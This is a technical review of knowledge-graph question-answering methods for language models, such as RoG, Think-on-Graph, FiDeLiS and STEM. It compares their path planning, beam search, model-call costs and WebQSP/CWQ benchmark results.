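| Version | WebQSP precision | WebQSP F1 | CWQ precision | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RoG | 74.8 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| No planning, so no paths | 57.3 | 49.7 | 35.4 | 33.8 |
| Random paths from the graph | 38.7 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Every retrieved endpoint counts as an answer | 46.9 | 49.6 | 18.9 | 22.3 |
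| The five most common endpoints count as answers | 54.8 | 48.0 | 22.9 | 26.5 |

Without planning, RoG's F1 on WebQSP falls from 70.8% to 49.7%. With random paths it falls to 35.2%, even though every step of those paths is a real triple. The likely reason is that RoG's training teaches the model to take its answers from the paths in the prompt. If such a model is asked for Alice's child and given only the fact that Alice lives in Canberra, it may pick an answer from that fact. With no path, it falls back on parametric knowledge, which is fairly good for the well-known people and places in WebQSP. Precision is also lower with random paths than with none (38.7% against 57.3%), so a larger share of the model's answers are wrong.

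On CWQ, by contrast, random paths score slightly higher than no paths. The model knows fewer of the answers there, so random paths have fewer correct answers to spoil, and a random path near the topic entity may happen to contain something useful. Luo and colleagues state without qualification that random paths are worse than none, but their figures support this only for WebQSP.

The last two rows show how much the system depends on the model's final choice. On CWQ, fewer than one in five of the entities at the ends of the retrieved paths were right answers. One reason is that a relation path can't require an answer to meet two separate conditions. To find which of Walt Disney's children died of lung cancer, RoG retrieved separate paths from "Walt Disney" and "Lung cancer", and the model had to pick out Sharon Mae Disney, who appeared in both. Proposing more relation paths covered more of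 the right answers but also added noise, and the final F1 barely changed.

Planning relation paths helped least on the longest questions. Errors in a proposed path compound, as errors in recalled facts do. In CWQ, planning raised F1 by 32 points on one-hop questions (from 31.0% to 62.9%), by 25 points on two-hop questions, and by 15 points on questions with three or more hops (to only 37.8%).

The planner can also supply paths to a different model. When Luo and colleagues gave RoG's retrieved paths to the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT, its Hits@1 rose from 66.8% to 81.5% on WebQSP and from 39.9% to 52.7% on CWQ. ChatGPT had no training on the graph, so the gain came from the prompt. This is better evidence that the paths help than the comparison with untrained LLaMA2.

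### Relations that the graph lacks

The planning stage does not restrict the model to relations that exist in the graph. The model learns Freebase's relation names from examples and generates them piece by piece, so it can misspell a name or combine parts of two real names into one that is not in the graph. Even a real relation may not connect a particular entity to anything. For example, the Greek island of Corfu has no "official language" link because that relation applies to countries in Freebase.

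Sui and colleagues tried to measure the problem by counting the individual steps in the paths that RoG produced on WebQSP. Only 67% of the steps were in the graph. The other 33% either had a format error or referred to a fact missing from the graph, and the analysis doesn't separate the two. The 33% is a share of steps, so it doesn't mean that a third of RoG's answers were wrong. The steps counted must come from text that the model itself wrote, because the breadth-first search that supplies paths to the final prompt returns only triples in the graph.

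A 33% error rate is compatible with RoG's high scores because the system proposes three paths and needs only one to be valid. If each step were independently valid with probability 0.67, a two-hop path would be valid 45% of the time, and at least one of three such paths would be valid 83% of the time. The errors probably cluster, however, since a question about an unfamiliar subject is likely to produce errors in all three paths. When invented relations make all three invalid, RoG has no paths to use as evidence, and the model can answer only from memory.

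### Adding and ranking paths

*Reliable Reasoning Path* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps a planner much like RoG's and adds a small neural network as a second source of paths. The network works on the graph's own triples, so it doesn't depend on a language model spelling a relation correctly. It starts with all the probability on the topic entity and, at each step, passes probability to neighboring entities, favoring relations that fit the question. During training it also works backward from the known answer, and the training penalizes disagreement between the two directions about which entities lie in between.

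The system then scores every path for its relevance to the question:

score = *λ*₁ × semantic similarity + *λ*₂ × structural similarity

The semantic part of the score compares the language model's representations of the question and the path, and the structural part compares the small network's representations of them. The two parts have equal weight on WebQSP, but the structural part has 90% of the weight on CWQ. With the WebQSP weights, a path with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.75, and one with 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.50. A cutoff of 0.6 worked best in the paper's tests on WebQSP, and it would keep the first path and discard the second. The surviving paths go into the prompt in order, with a note that the first is the most important.

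One example asks for the official language of the area where the newspaper *Zerkalo Nedeli* circulates. RoG retrieved the languages of the newspaper itself (English, Russian and Ukrainian) and answered "Russian". The new system also found a two-hop path from the newspaper to Ukraine to the Ukrainian language, ranked it first and gave the expected answer, "Ukrainian". Training on shortest paths encourages RoG's mistake because a one-hop link connects the newspaper to Ukrainian, so the longer path that matches the question better would never appear among the training examples. Even the longer path doesn't match the question exactly, since it uses the languages spoken in Ukraine, not the official one.

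Reliable Reasoning Path reached a Hits@1 of 90.0% on WebQSP and 64.5% on CWQ, 4.3 and 1.9 points above RoG. F1 rose less, to 72.5% and 56.5%. On WebQSP, the language model's proposals alone gave a Hits@1 of 84.8%. Adding the second source raised this to 88.3%, and ranking added the last 1.7 points. With ChatGPT writing the answers, the gains over RoG's paths were larger, at 8 points on WebQSP and 10 on CWQ. Xiao and colleagues don't describe any check that a proposed relation exists, so the language model can still invent one, although the system then has other paths to use.

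### Teaching the planner the graph's vocabulary

*STEM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with invented relations, using the term "schema hallucination" for a relation that sounds plausible but isn't in the graph. Its example is the question "which airport to fly into rome". A planner that doesn't know Freebase might write the relation "fly into", but Freebase records the fact under "location.location.nearby_airports".

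STEM (Structure-Tracing Evidence Mining) splits planning between two models trained for the task. One rewrites the question as simple statements with a placeholder for each unknown, such as "rome's nearby airport is [ENT1]". The other translates each statement into a triple that uses Freebase's names. To teach the models more of these names, Yu and colleagues took random pieces of the graph, hid some of the entities, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions that the pieces would answer. This produced about 215,000 extra training examples, in which every relation came from the graph. Adding them raised Hits@1 on CWQ from 67.0% to 74.1%.

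The planner can still choose the wrong relation name, so STEM doesn't require an exact match. At each step, it compares the planned triple with the triples around the current entity in the graph and favors the most similar. It adds 0.5 to the score of any triple in a small "guidance graph", which a neural network selects as likely to be relevant to the whole question. For a question about which European Union country has Brussels as its capital, the planner linked the country to the EU with "contained by", while the relevant triple in Freebase lists Belgium among the EU's founders. The two relations have a similarity of 0.64, but the bonus raised the score to 1.14 and the search chose the right triple. Without the guidance graph, Hits@1 on CWQ fell by about 10 points.

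Loose matching can retrieve irrelevant facts because it always returns something similar, even if the graph has no suitable fact. In the same example, STEM also retrieved triples about France and Paris, which the answering model had to ignore.

Comparing these systems is difficult because they use different models to write the answer. The table lists that model separately.

| Source of paths | Model that writes the answer | WebQSP Hits@1 | CWQ Hits@1 |
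|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | LLaMA2-Chat-7B, trained | 85.7% | 62.6% |
| RoG | ChatGPT | 81.5% | 52.7% |
| RoG | GPT-4o | 88.1% | 69.6% |
| Reliable Reasoning Path | LLaMA2-Chat-7B, trained | 90.0% | 64.5% |
| Reliable Reasoning Path | ChatGPT | 89.9% | 63.1% |
| Reliable Reasoning Path | GPT-4o-mini | 91.1% | 71.7% |
| STEM | GPT-4o | 90.9% | 74.1% |

STEM scores 11.5 points higher on CWQ than RoG's original result, but only 4.5 points higher when GPT-4o writes the answers for both. More than half of the 11.5-point gap therefore comes from a better answering model. Yu and colleagues did not compare STEM with Reliable Reasoning Path, which does about as well on WebQSP using a smaller answering model.

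A strong general model can't easily replace the trained planner. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o do the planning, with a few examples in its prompt, Hits@1 on CWQ fell from 74.1% to 50.4%. That is lower than the 59.4% GPT-4o scored by reasoning step by step without a graph. Poor paths can be worse than none, as with RoG's random paths on WebQSP. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably know more of Freebase's names, but it would have the same difficulty with a private graph whose names it had never seen.

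Even with a trained planner, faulty retrieval remains the main source of error. In an analysis of results on WebQSP, STEM answered 5.5% of questions wrongly after retrieving the wrong evidence, and 4.1% wrongly despite retrieving the right evidence. It answered another 7.3% correctly despite retrieving the wrong evidence, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to the model's parametric knowledge. By their count, about one in twelve of the right answers did not come from the graph.

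All three methods have to learn the names in a particular graph. Training RoG on Freebase took 38 hours on two A100 processors. Adapting it to a film database with only nine relations took two more hours and 1,000 questions, and gave a Hits@1 of 89.0%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that STEM may not transfer well to graphs it hasn't seen. But proposing whole paths is fast, because the number of language model calls doesn't grow with path length. In Yu and colleagues' timings on WebQSP, RoG took 3.8 seconds per question and STEM took 5.8, while FiDeLiS, which chooses one hop at a time, took 35.

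## How does beam search build a path step by step?

RoG's planner must have learned a graph's relation names before it receives any part of the graph. The step-by-step approach removes this requirement by giving the model a list of the available relations at each hop. For the question about which airport to fly into for Rome, the list would include Freebase's name "nearby_airports", so the model would not have to produce it from memory. Sun and colleagues introduced Think-on-Graph (ToG), which takes this approach, in 2023. An earlier system, StructGPT, also had a language model explore a graph, and Sun and colleagues regard it as a special case of their method. ToG needs no training and uses only an ordinary chat model, prompts with worked examples, and a few fixed database queries.

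### One round of the search

ToG keeps up to *N* reasoning paths at a time, where *N* is the beam width, and extends them by one hop per round. In their main tests, Sun and colleagues set *N* to 3 and allowed at most three rounds.

1. Find the topic entities: the model extracts them from the question and keeps up to *N*.
2. List the relations: two fixed queries fetch every relation that leads out of, or into, the entity at the end of each path.
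3. Prune the relations: the model reads the question and the list, picks the most useful relations and scores each from 0 to 1. The search keeps the best *N*.
4. List the entities: a program follows each remaining relation in the graph and fetches the entities it reaches.
5. Prune the entities: the model scores these in the same way, which leaves up to *N* paths, each one hop longer.
6. Check: the model reads the paths and answers yes or no to whether they are enough to answer the question. If yes, it writes the answer. If no, the search returns to step 2.

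ToG takes the candidates for each next step from the knowledge graph. Every step of a retrieved path is therefore a triple in the graph, so the path can't contain invented relations, which are a problem for RoG. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) contrasts this with two other systems that use beam search, in which the model itself generates the candidates.

The scores are less dependable. In many uses of beam search, a program calculates them from probabilities, but in ToG the model writes them out as text. The prompt also requires the scores within each list to add up to 1, which makes scores from different lists hard to compare. Suppose one path ends at an entity with three useful relations and another ends at an entity with none. The model might give the useful relations about 0.33 each and the second entity's best relation 0.6, so a useless relation would rank first.

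### The Canberra question

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about which party has the majority in the country that contains Canberra. Their example graph has no "majority party" relation, so a database query that relied on one would return nothing.

ToG starts from Canberra, the only topic entity. With a width of 3, the first round keeps these relations:

| Relation kept | Entity reached |
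|---|---|
| capital of | Australia |
| country | Australia |
| territory | Australian Capital Territory |

Each relation leads to a single entity, so each entity scores 1 and there is nothing to prune. Two of the three paths end at Australia, which means the beam covers only two different places. Neither place is a political party, and the search continues. The second round finds the prime minister:

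Canberra → capital of → Australia → prime minister → Anthony Albanese

The model now rates its information as sufficient and names the Labor Party. But the path ends at Anthony Albanese and no triple in it mentions a party, so the last fact comes from the model's parametric knowledge. That fact is correct, since the Parliament of Australia's *Hon Anthony Albanese MP* page gives his party as the Australian Labor Party. The answer also depends on the prime minister's party having a majority. This is usually true in Australia, but Labor governed without one from 2010 to 2013.

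ToG's prompts encourage this use of memory. In the check, the model has to say whether it can answer "with these triples and your knowledge", and the final prompt has similar wording. Sun and colleagues present this as a strength because it lets the system work around gaps in the graph. Another of their examples is a question about the home state of the team whose fight song is "Renegade". Reasoning from memory, ChatGPT chose the Florida State Seminoles and answered "Florida". ToG found the obscure fact in the graph, a triple linking the song to the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the model added the well-known fact that the Steelers are from Pennsylvania.

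The drawback is that a reader can confirm every step of the path except the one that produces the answer. In other cases the path contributes nothing. Sun and colleagues attribute about a fifth of ToG's correct answers to the model's memory alone.

ToG answers some questions from the model's memory by design. If the model still answers "no" at the check after the last round, ToG discards the paths and has the model answer from the question alone, as an ordinary chatbot would, with the usual risk of hallucination. Sun and colleagues don't describe any warning to the user when this happens, although the program could easily add one because this step runs only after the search has failed. Declining to answer would be safer, but it would get no credit under the accuracy scores they used.

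### How many model calls the search needs

In each round, the model prunes relations once for each of the *N* paths, prunes entities up to *N* times, and makes one check. That is at most 2*N* + 1 calls per round. Over *D* rounds, with one more call to write the answer, the maximum is

*D* × (2*N* + 1) + 1 = 2*ND* + *D* + 1

For *N* = *D* = 3, this gives 22 calls, compared with one for asking the model directly. An entity with hundreds of relations makes the prompt longer but doesn't add calls, because the whole list goes into one prompt. The formula leaves out the first step, for which Li counts two prompts, one to extract the topic entities and one to choose among them. Including these would bring the maximum to 24.

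Most searches stop early. Sun and colleagues measured an average of 14.3 calls per question on CWQ, 11.2 on WebQSP, and 8.7 on SimpleQuestions, a dataset of one-hop questions. By the formula, a search that stops after one round takes at most 8 calls, so some searches on SimpleQuestions must have continued past the first hop, unless the count includes the calls that find topic entities.

A search can also use fewer calls than the formula gives for the same number of rounds. The Canberra search starts from one entity, so its first round needs one call to prune relations instead of three. If the program skips pruning when a relation leads to only one entity, the first round takes two calls. The second round takes at most seven and the answer takes one, so the whole search takes at most 10 calls, compared with the formula's 15 for two rounds.

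### ToG-R and other ways to save calls

Sun and colleagues also tested ToG-R (the R stands for "relation"), a version in which the model still chooses the relations but a program picks the entities at random. This removes up to *N* model calls from each round and lowers the maximum total to *ND* + *D* + 1, or 13 for *N* = *D* = 3.

Random choice is less risky than it may seem because it only determines where the next hop starts. At each check, the model still receives the chains of relations and all the entities they reach. Sun and colleagues reason that entities reached through the same relation are usually of the same type and have similar relations of their own. For example, if a search has reached 50 actors, nearly all of them will have a "place of birth" relation. The relation is therefore easy to find, but the place it leads to depends on the actor chosen. If only one of 100 entities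 leads to the answer, a random choice of three will include it 3% of the time.

ToG-R has an advantage when entities have no readable names. Freebase often routes a fact through an unnamed intermediate node, as in the Barack Obama example in the first section, and a model can't judge the relevance of a node without a name. One question in the paper is which state contains the college where Sampson Salter Blowers, an 18th-century lawyer, was a graduate student. ToG-R followed an education relation from Blowers to an unnamed record, then an "institution" relation to Harvard College, without scoring the record. The model then supplied "Massachusetts" from memory.

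Scoring all the current paths' candidates in one prompt also saves calls. Each pruning step then takes one call regardless of the beam width, and the maximum for ToG falls to 3*D* + 1. This should also make the scores easier to compare, because they come from the same list. According to Li, a successor called Think-on-Graph 2.0 prunes relations this way. Replacing the language model with a text-similarity tool for all the pruning saves the most calls, leaving only those for the checks and the final answer.

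The table gives the maximum number of calls for each version with a width of 3, excluding those that find the topic entities.

| Version | Stops after 1 hop | After 2 hops | After 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| ToG-R | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| ToG, one call per pruning step | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| ToG, text-similarity tool for pruning | 2 | 3 | 4 |

### Accuracy compared with step-by-step prompting

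Sun and colleagues compared both versions with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step from memory after reading a few worked examples. The scores are Hits@1, in percent.

| Model | CWQ: chain of thought | CWQ: ToG | CWQ: ToG-R | WebQSP: chain of thought | WebQSP: ToG | WebQSP: ToG-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 39.1 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 63.7 | 68.9 |
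| ChatGPT | 38.8 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 82.6 | 81.9 |

The paper reports conflicting scores for CWQ. Its main results give ToG-R the higher score with ChatGPT and GPT-4, as above, but its comparison of the three models swaps the two methods' scores. The main results are probably right, because a table in the appendix agrees with them and ToG-R is also ahead with Llama 2. If so, ToG-R was slightly better on the harder dataset even though it makes fewer calls to the language model. Either way, the better of the two methods beat chain of thought by 18.5 to 23.5 points on CWQ and by 11.5 to 15.3 points on WebQSP.

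GPT-4 gained the most on both datasets, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that stronger models benefit more from a graph. They also conclude that a small model with ToG can replace a large one without it. The CWQ results are good evidence for this, since Llama 2 with either version of ToG scored well above GPT-4's 46.0% without it. On WebQSP, Llama 2 beat GPT-4's 67.3% only with ToG-R, and by less than two points.

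The comparison may overstate ToG's advantage. The chain-of-thought prompt contains six worked examples, and at least two of them are wrong. One asks which artist was nominated for an award for "You Drive Me Crazy", identifies her as Britney Spears, and then answers Jason Allen Alexander, to whom she was briefly married. Another names the author of India's national anthem, "Jana Gana Mana", as "Bharoto Bhagyo Bidhata", which is a title of the song the anthem comes from. The author was Rabindranath Tagore. Models mostly learn the format from such examples, so the errors may do little harm. But in these tests chain of thought did slightly worse on WebQSP than asking ChatGPT directly (62.2% against 63.3%), while in the results that Luo and colleagues compiled, it raised ChatGPT's Hit by 14 points. Part of that difference could come from the scoring.

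Two of the paper's most striking figures are also misleading. Sun and colleagues report improvements of 51.8 points on GrailQA, another set of Freebase questions, and 42.9 points on Zero-Shot RE, which tests single facts. They calculated both by subtracting ChatGPT's baseline score from their method's score with GPT-4. The baseline is self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. When both scores come from ChatGPT, the improvement on GrailQA is 39.1 points, which is still large, and the improvement on Zero-Shot RE is almost the same as reported.

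The models in the table are also old. In Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 59.4% on CWQ without a graph, 13 points above the GPT-4 score in the table. As models recall more from memory, a graph of well-known facts adds less.

ToG got these results without any training, and with GPT-4 it beat the best earlier systems on six of the paper's nine datasets. The margin on WebQSP was only half a point. Sun and colleagues also ran ToG on Wikidata by changing the lookup functions, though it scored lower with Wikidata on these questions, which were based on Freebase.

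Whether ToG is especially good at multi-hop questions depends on the comparison. Sun and colleagues point out that it did poorly on SimpleQuestions, where ChatGPT with ToG scored 53.6% and the best trained system scored 85.8%. But chain of thought scored 20.3% there, so ToG's gain was 33 points, larger than its gain on CWQ. Grouping each dataset's questions by the number of relations they require gives better evidence. Chain of thought became less accurate as that number rose, while ToG's accuracy held up better, particularly on CWQ. This is consistent with errors compounding across hops, which a search can reduce by looking up some of the hops.

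### Why it helps to keep several paths

To test the value of a wide beam, Sun and colleagues also ran a single-path version. At each depth, it took the highest-scoring path and asked the model whether that path alone was enough to answer the question. This and the other tests of ToG's design used ChatGPT and a random sample of 1,000 questions from each dataset.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
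| Single best path | 30.1% | 46.1% |
| Chain of thought, no graph | 37.6% | 62.0% |
| ToG, three paths | 58.8% | 76.2% |
| ToG-R, three paths | 59.2% | 75.1% |

Using only the top path was worse than not using the graph at all. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model's scoring errors, which build up from hop to hop. For example, if the right relation ranked first 70% of the time and in the top three 90% of the time, a two-hop search would stay on the right path 49% of the time if it kept one path and about 81% of the time if it kept three.

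Keeping several paths also lets the model correct a bad ranking when it writes the answer, or ignore paths that don't help answer the question. In one example, the question is who influenced Arthur Miller and was himself influenced by the ancient writer Lucian. ToG's top path, with a score of 0.75, runs from Miller to William Shakespeare to Lucian and contains the answer. The second path goes from Lucian to Socrates to Parmenides, and the third goes from Miller to an unnamed education record and back to Miller. The model ignored the second and third paths and answered "Shakespeare". Later systems try several ways to recover paths that the search pruned.

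Sun and colleagues then varied the width and the maximum depth from 1 to 4. Accuracy rose with both, but the gains from depth shrank after three hops because few questions need more. In an earlier version of the paper, Sun and colleagues reported a higher score for GPT-4 on CWQ, 72.5% with a width and depth of 4, compared with 69.5% in the final version with both set to 3. Both scores appear under ToG-R in the main results. The three-point gain is modest given that the larger search raises ToG-R's maximum from 13 calls per question to 21.

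How the prompt presents the paths made less difference for ToG. Listing them as triples gave the best results, but on CWQ the alternatives were within two points, a difference too small to mean much with 1,000 questions. On WebQSP, turning the triples into sentences lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 73%. Errors in the conversion may have contributed, since Sun and colleagues' own example turns (Canberra, capital of, Australia) into "The capital of Canberra is Australia", which reverses the fact. Sentences lowered ToG-R's accuracy much more, by about nine points on CWQ and eight on WebQSP. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the length of the prompts, since ToG-R has to describe every entity its relations reach.

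### Pruning without a language model

ToG makes most of its language model calls to prune candidates, so Sun and colleagues tried two pruning tools that need less computation. BM25 ranks candidates by the words they share with the question, while SentenceBERT, a small neural network, ranks them by similarity in meaning. Each tool keeps the relations and entities most similar to the question, and the language model only makes the checks and writes the answer.

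| What does the pruning | ToG, CWQ | ToG, WebQSP | ToG-R, CWQ | ToG-R, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.8% | 76.2% | 59.2% | 75.1% |
| SentenceBERT | 51.7% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 60.1% |
| BM25 | 51.4% | 58.7% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The average loss across the two tools and two versions was 8.4 points on CWQ and 15.1 on WebQSP. On CWQ, even the weakest combination scored well above chain of thought's 37.6%. On WebQSP, three of the four combinations scored below the 62.0% that chain of thought reached without the graph.

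The Canberra question suggests why. It is about a majority party, but the relation that leads to the answer is "prime minister". The two phrases share no words, and a tool that measures similarity might not connect them. A language model can connect them using its parametric knowledge of how governments work. ToG therefore relies on this kind of knowledge to find the facts, even when the facts come from the graph.

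Widening the beam from 3 to 5 recovered some of the accuracy ToG lost by pruning with SentenceBERT instead of ChatGPT, raising it from 66.3% to 68.5% on WebQSP. This added no language model calls, because SentenceBERT did the extra scoring. Accuracy was still almost eight points lower than with ChatGPT pruning, but ToG made at most 4 calls instead of 22.

### Which errors became less common

Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong answers from direct prompting, chain of thought and ToG into hallucinations, refusals and format errors. On GrailQA, ToG reduced hallucinations by 50% and refusals by 60%. Format errors rose slightly because the longer text sometimes exceeded the output limit, but they stayed below 3%.

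Because the paper defines hallucination broadly, the drop in hallucinations mostly restates the gain in accuracy. ChatGPT's accuracy on GrailQA rose from 28.1% with chain of thought to 68.7% with ToG, so its total error rate fell by 56%, from 71.9% to 31.3%. GrailQA is a favorable example, since the same calculation gives drops of only 37% on WebQSP and 30% on CWQ.

The separate figure for refusals is still useful because a system can reduce hallucinations by declining more questions, or reduce refusals by guessing more often. Both fell on GrailQA, so ToG did not simply exchange one for the other. Sun and colleagues expect a wider and deeper search to remove more errors. That would help when the search missed the right path, but not when the model had the right path and misread it.

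They also compared the relations in ToG's paths with those in each dataset's own database query, to check whether ToG reached its right answers by the expected route. Averaged over CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA, the paths fully matched the query's relations for about 30% of the right answers and included none of them for about 21%. Sun and colleagues interpret the second group as evidence that ToG discovers new routes through the graph. Some of these routes are probably legitimate, since Freebase often records the same fact in more than one way. But the model could also have answered from memory in these cases, and the overlap figures alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

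## Why does beam search miss the right path, and what helps?

Beam search has to choose which paths to keep before the program has fetched what they lead to, so it can lose the answer by dropping a relation that looks useless at the current hop. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight-over-Graph*, call this pruning "myopic", and several newer systems try to correct it.

### A relation that looks useless at the first hop

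Suppose again that someone asks who Alice's child is, and that the graph has three triples starting at Alice. A program scores each possible step by how closely the names of its relation and its entity match the question, up to a maximum of 2. These are made-up numbers:

| First step | Score | Best second step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| childhood home → Leeds | 1.00 | country → United Kingdom | 0.30 |
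| school → Hill Primary | 0.90 | head teacher → Erin | 0.50 |
| married to → Bob | 0.75 | father of → Charlie | 1.30 |

With a beam width of 2, the search keeps the childhood home and the school and discards the marriage. The second hop then leads only to the United Kingdom and Erin, and neither is Alice's child. The program never considers "father of → Charlie", which scores 1.30, because it fetches second steps only for the paths it has kept.

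The search fails here partly because it scores by wording alone. "Childhood home" ranks first because it contains the word "child", and a language model would probably rate the marriage higher. But for some questions, no scorer that considers only one hop can reliably pick the right path. Hong and colleagues give the example of which song by a certain singer won a certain award. Every first step leads from the singer to a song through the same relation, so nothing at that hop distinguishes the winning song from the others. If the singer recorded 40 songs and the search keeps two, it has a 5% chance of keeping the right one. Starting from the award instead would help only if the award had few winners.

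The search can also stop at the wrong time. Sui and colleagues describe a question about the form of government in the country that uses the Iranian rial. ToG found a path from the rial to Iran to "Islamic republic", which is one of the expected answers. It then took one more step, to the countries with that form of government, and answered "Iran".

Stopping too early is just as harmful. In one of Hong and colleagues' cases, the question is who leads the country whose national anthem is "Libya, Libya, Libya". A hop-by-hop search reached Libya and the unnamed node that records its prime minister, but stopped there and answered "Unknown". One more triple would have supplied the expected name, Abdullah al-Thani. Hong and colleagues present this as an example of myopic pruning, although the search had kept the right branch.

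### Scoring a step by what comes after it

Like ToG, FiDeLiS (Sui et al., 2024) explores the graph one hop at a time and needs no training. The main difference is that FiDeLiS narrows the options with a program that needs less compute before giving them to the language model.

1. The language model lists keywords and relation names that might be useful, writes a short plan, and turns the question into a statement with a blank in it.
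2. An embedding tool, which represents phrases as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, finds the entities and relations closest to the keywords.
3. The program combines these into possible next steps and scores each one.
4. The language model reads the plan, the paths so far and the best-scoring steps, and chooses which paths to keep.

The score in the third step includes a look-ahead term:

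*S* = *S*₀ + *α* × max *S*₀(next hop)

*S*₀ is the similarity of the relation to the question plus the similarity of the entity, as in the table above. The second term takes the best score among the steps available one hop further on, and *α* sets how much that counts. With Sui and colleagues' value of 0.3, the three options from Alice score as follows:

- childhood home: 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 1.09
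- school: 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 1.05
- married to: 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.30 = 1.14

The marriage moves from last place to first, so the search can find Charlie. If *α* were 0.1, the marriage would score only 0.88, and the search would still discard it.

The formula should also help with the song question, since the winning song is one hop from an award mentioned in the question. But one hop of look-ahead is not always enough. Freebase records marriages through an unnamed node, so looking one hop past Alice's "married to" relation would reach only Bob and miss "father of → Charlie", which is one hop further.

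Sui and colleagues tested the look-ahead term by removing only that term from the retrieval step. Adding it back raised Hits@1 on WebQSP from 83.2% to 84.4%, and accuracy on 300 multiple-choice medical questions from 44.3% to 46.5%. Those gains amount to about 20 and six questions, respectively, so chance could explain much of them. WebQSP is also a poor test of look-ahead because most of its questions need only one hop.

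The retrieval step as a whole matters more. When Sui and colleagues replaced it with a plain similarity search, Hits@1 with GPT-3.5 fell from 79.3% to 72.4% on WebQSP and from 63.1% to 57.1% on CWQ. But retrieval can also prune correct steps, which the language model then cannot choose. On CWQ, the program's candidates included only 73% of the correct steps for one-hop paths and 63% for the longest ones.

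### Checking whether the path answers the question

FiDeLiS also changes the test for stopping. It fills the blank in its statement with the entity at the end of the path and checks whether the statement follows from the path, whereas ToG asks the model whether the paths are sufficient. FiDeLiS separately checks whether each new step follows from the ones before it and drops steps that fail.

Sui and colleagues use the example question "Who is the ex-wife of Justin Bieber's father?" The path links Bieber to his father, Jeremy Bieber, and links Jeremy to Erin Wagner through a "married to" relation. The model has to judge whether it follows that "Erin Wagner is the ex-wife of Justin Bieber's father". Strictly, it does not, because neither triple mentions a divorce. Sui and colleagues call this check deductive, but a language model makes the yes-or-no judgment and can fill such a gap from its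 parametric knowledge.

The check still appears to help. Going back to ToG's kind of sufficiency test lowered Hits@1 with GPT-3.5 by 5.2 points on WebQSP and 5.9 on CWQ, a much bigger effect than that of the look-ahead term. Path lengths also moved closer to those of the datasets' own queries:

| Average path depth | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own path | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| ToG | 3.1 | 4.1 |
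| FiDeLiS | 2.4 | 2.8 |

These figures can't be plain hop counts, since WebQSP's questions average about 1.35 hops, but the methods can still be compared if Sui and colleagues measured them all the same way. ToG's paths were too long on both datasets. FiDeLiS's paths were close to the right length on WebQSP but too short on CWQ, so it may have replaced some late stops with early ones. In the Iranian example, it stopped at the right point and gave three correct forms of government but missed two others on the expected list.

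FiDeLiS averaged 10.7 model calls per question on WebQSP and 15.2 on CWQ, each within one call of ToG's average, so extra calls don't explain the improvement. But its default beam width and search depth are both 4, compared with 3 for ToG, so a larger search may account for part of its lead over ToG's published scores.

### Ranking whole paths

Another way to avoid an early mistake is to postpone pruning until the paths are complete. *Paths-over-Graph* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) first extracts the part of the graph within three hops of the topic entities. A language model breaks up the question, predicts how many hops the answer needs, and outlines the expected chain. A program then finds paths through all the topic entities, searching from both ends at once.

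The system then prunes the paths, using SentenceBERT to keep the 80 most similar to the outline and the language model to pick the best three. For the question about Alice, the model would compare "married to Bob, father of Charlie" with "childhood home Leeds, country United Kingdom", so the marriage no longer has to look useful by itself. If the three chosen paths are not enough, the system tries longer ones, then paths through entities that the model predicts might be relevant, and finally extends its existing paths one hop at a time.

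The method suits questions with several topic entities, because each one fixes another point on the path. With GPT-3.5, it answered 80.2% of CWQ's multi-entity questions correctly and 70.3% of its single-entity questions. For the song question, it would look for paths joining the singer to the award, which would exclude songs that didn't win.

Even with complete paths, accuracy depends on how well the system chooses among them. Tan and colleagues compared pruning strategies on 500 questions each from CWQ and WebQSP. When SentenceBERT did all the pruning, accuracy was 57.1% on CWQ and 86.4% on WebQSP. When the language model made the final selection, accuracy was 81.4% and 93.9%. Pruning by similarity of wording was nearly good enough for WebQSP's short questions, but on CWQ it left the system slightly below ToG's published 58.9%.

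The 81.4% may be GPT-4's score, although Tan and colleagues state that they ran these tests with GPT-3.5. Their main results list 81.4% on CWQ for GPT-4 and 74.7% for GPT-3.5. The same two figures appear in a test of summarizing the paths before answering, where accuracy on CWQ is 81.4% with summaries and 74.7% without. If the tables mix models, the benefit of summarizing could come entirely from using GPT-4, and the benefit of having a language model select the paths would shrink to about 18 points, which is still large.

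On CWQ, Tan and colleagues found that their system, Paths-over-Graph, made fewer model calls per question than ToG (9.1 against 21.3) but took longer (119 seconds against 79). Finding all the paths also takes work, because the extract for a CWQ question contained 3.5 million entities on average, and 1.6 million after the program removed irrelevant ones. An optional extra pruning step, in which the model compares only the first hops of the surviving paths and then extends them, cut the model's input during pruning by more than half but lowered accuracy by about two points.

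### Sending evidence back from distant entities

Foresight-over-Graph (FoG) extends look-ahead from one hop to three. A small neural network does most of the searching, and the language model works only with the results.

1. The language model breaks the question into sub-questions.
2. Starting from the topic entities, the network scores the surrounding triples and keeps any above a low threshold, for up to three hops.
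3. The program passes information inward, from the most distant entities toward the topic entities, and updates each entity along the way.
4. The network scores every triple again using this information, and sends those above a high threshold to the language model.
5. The language model decides which triples to keep in memory, then gives an answer or writes new sub-questions for another round.

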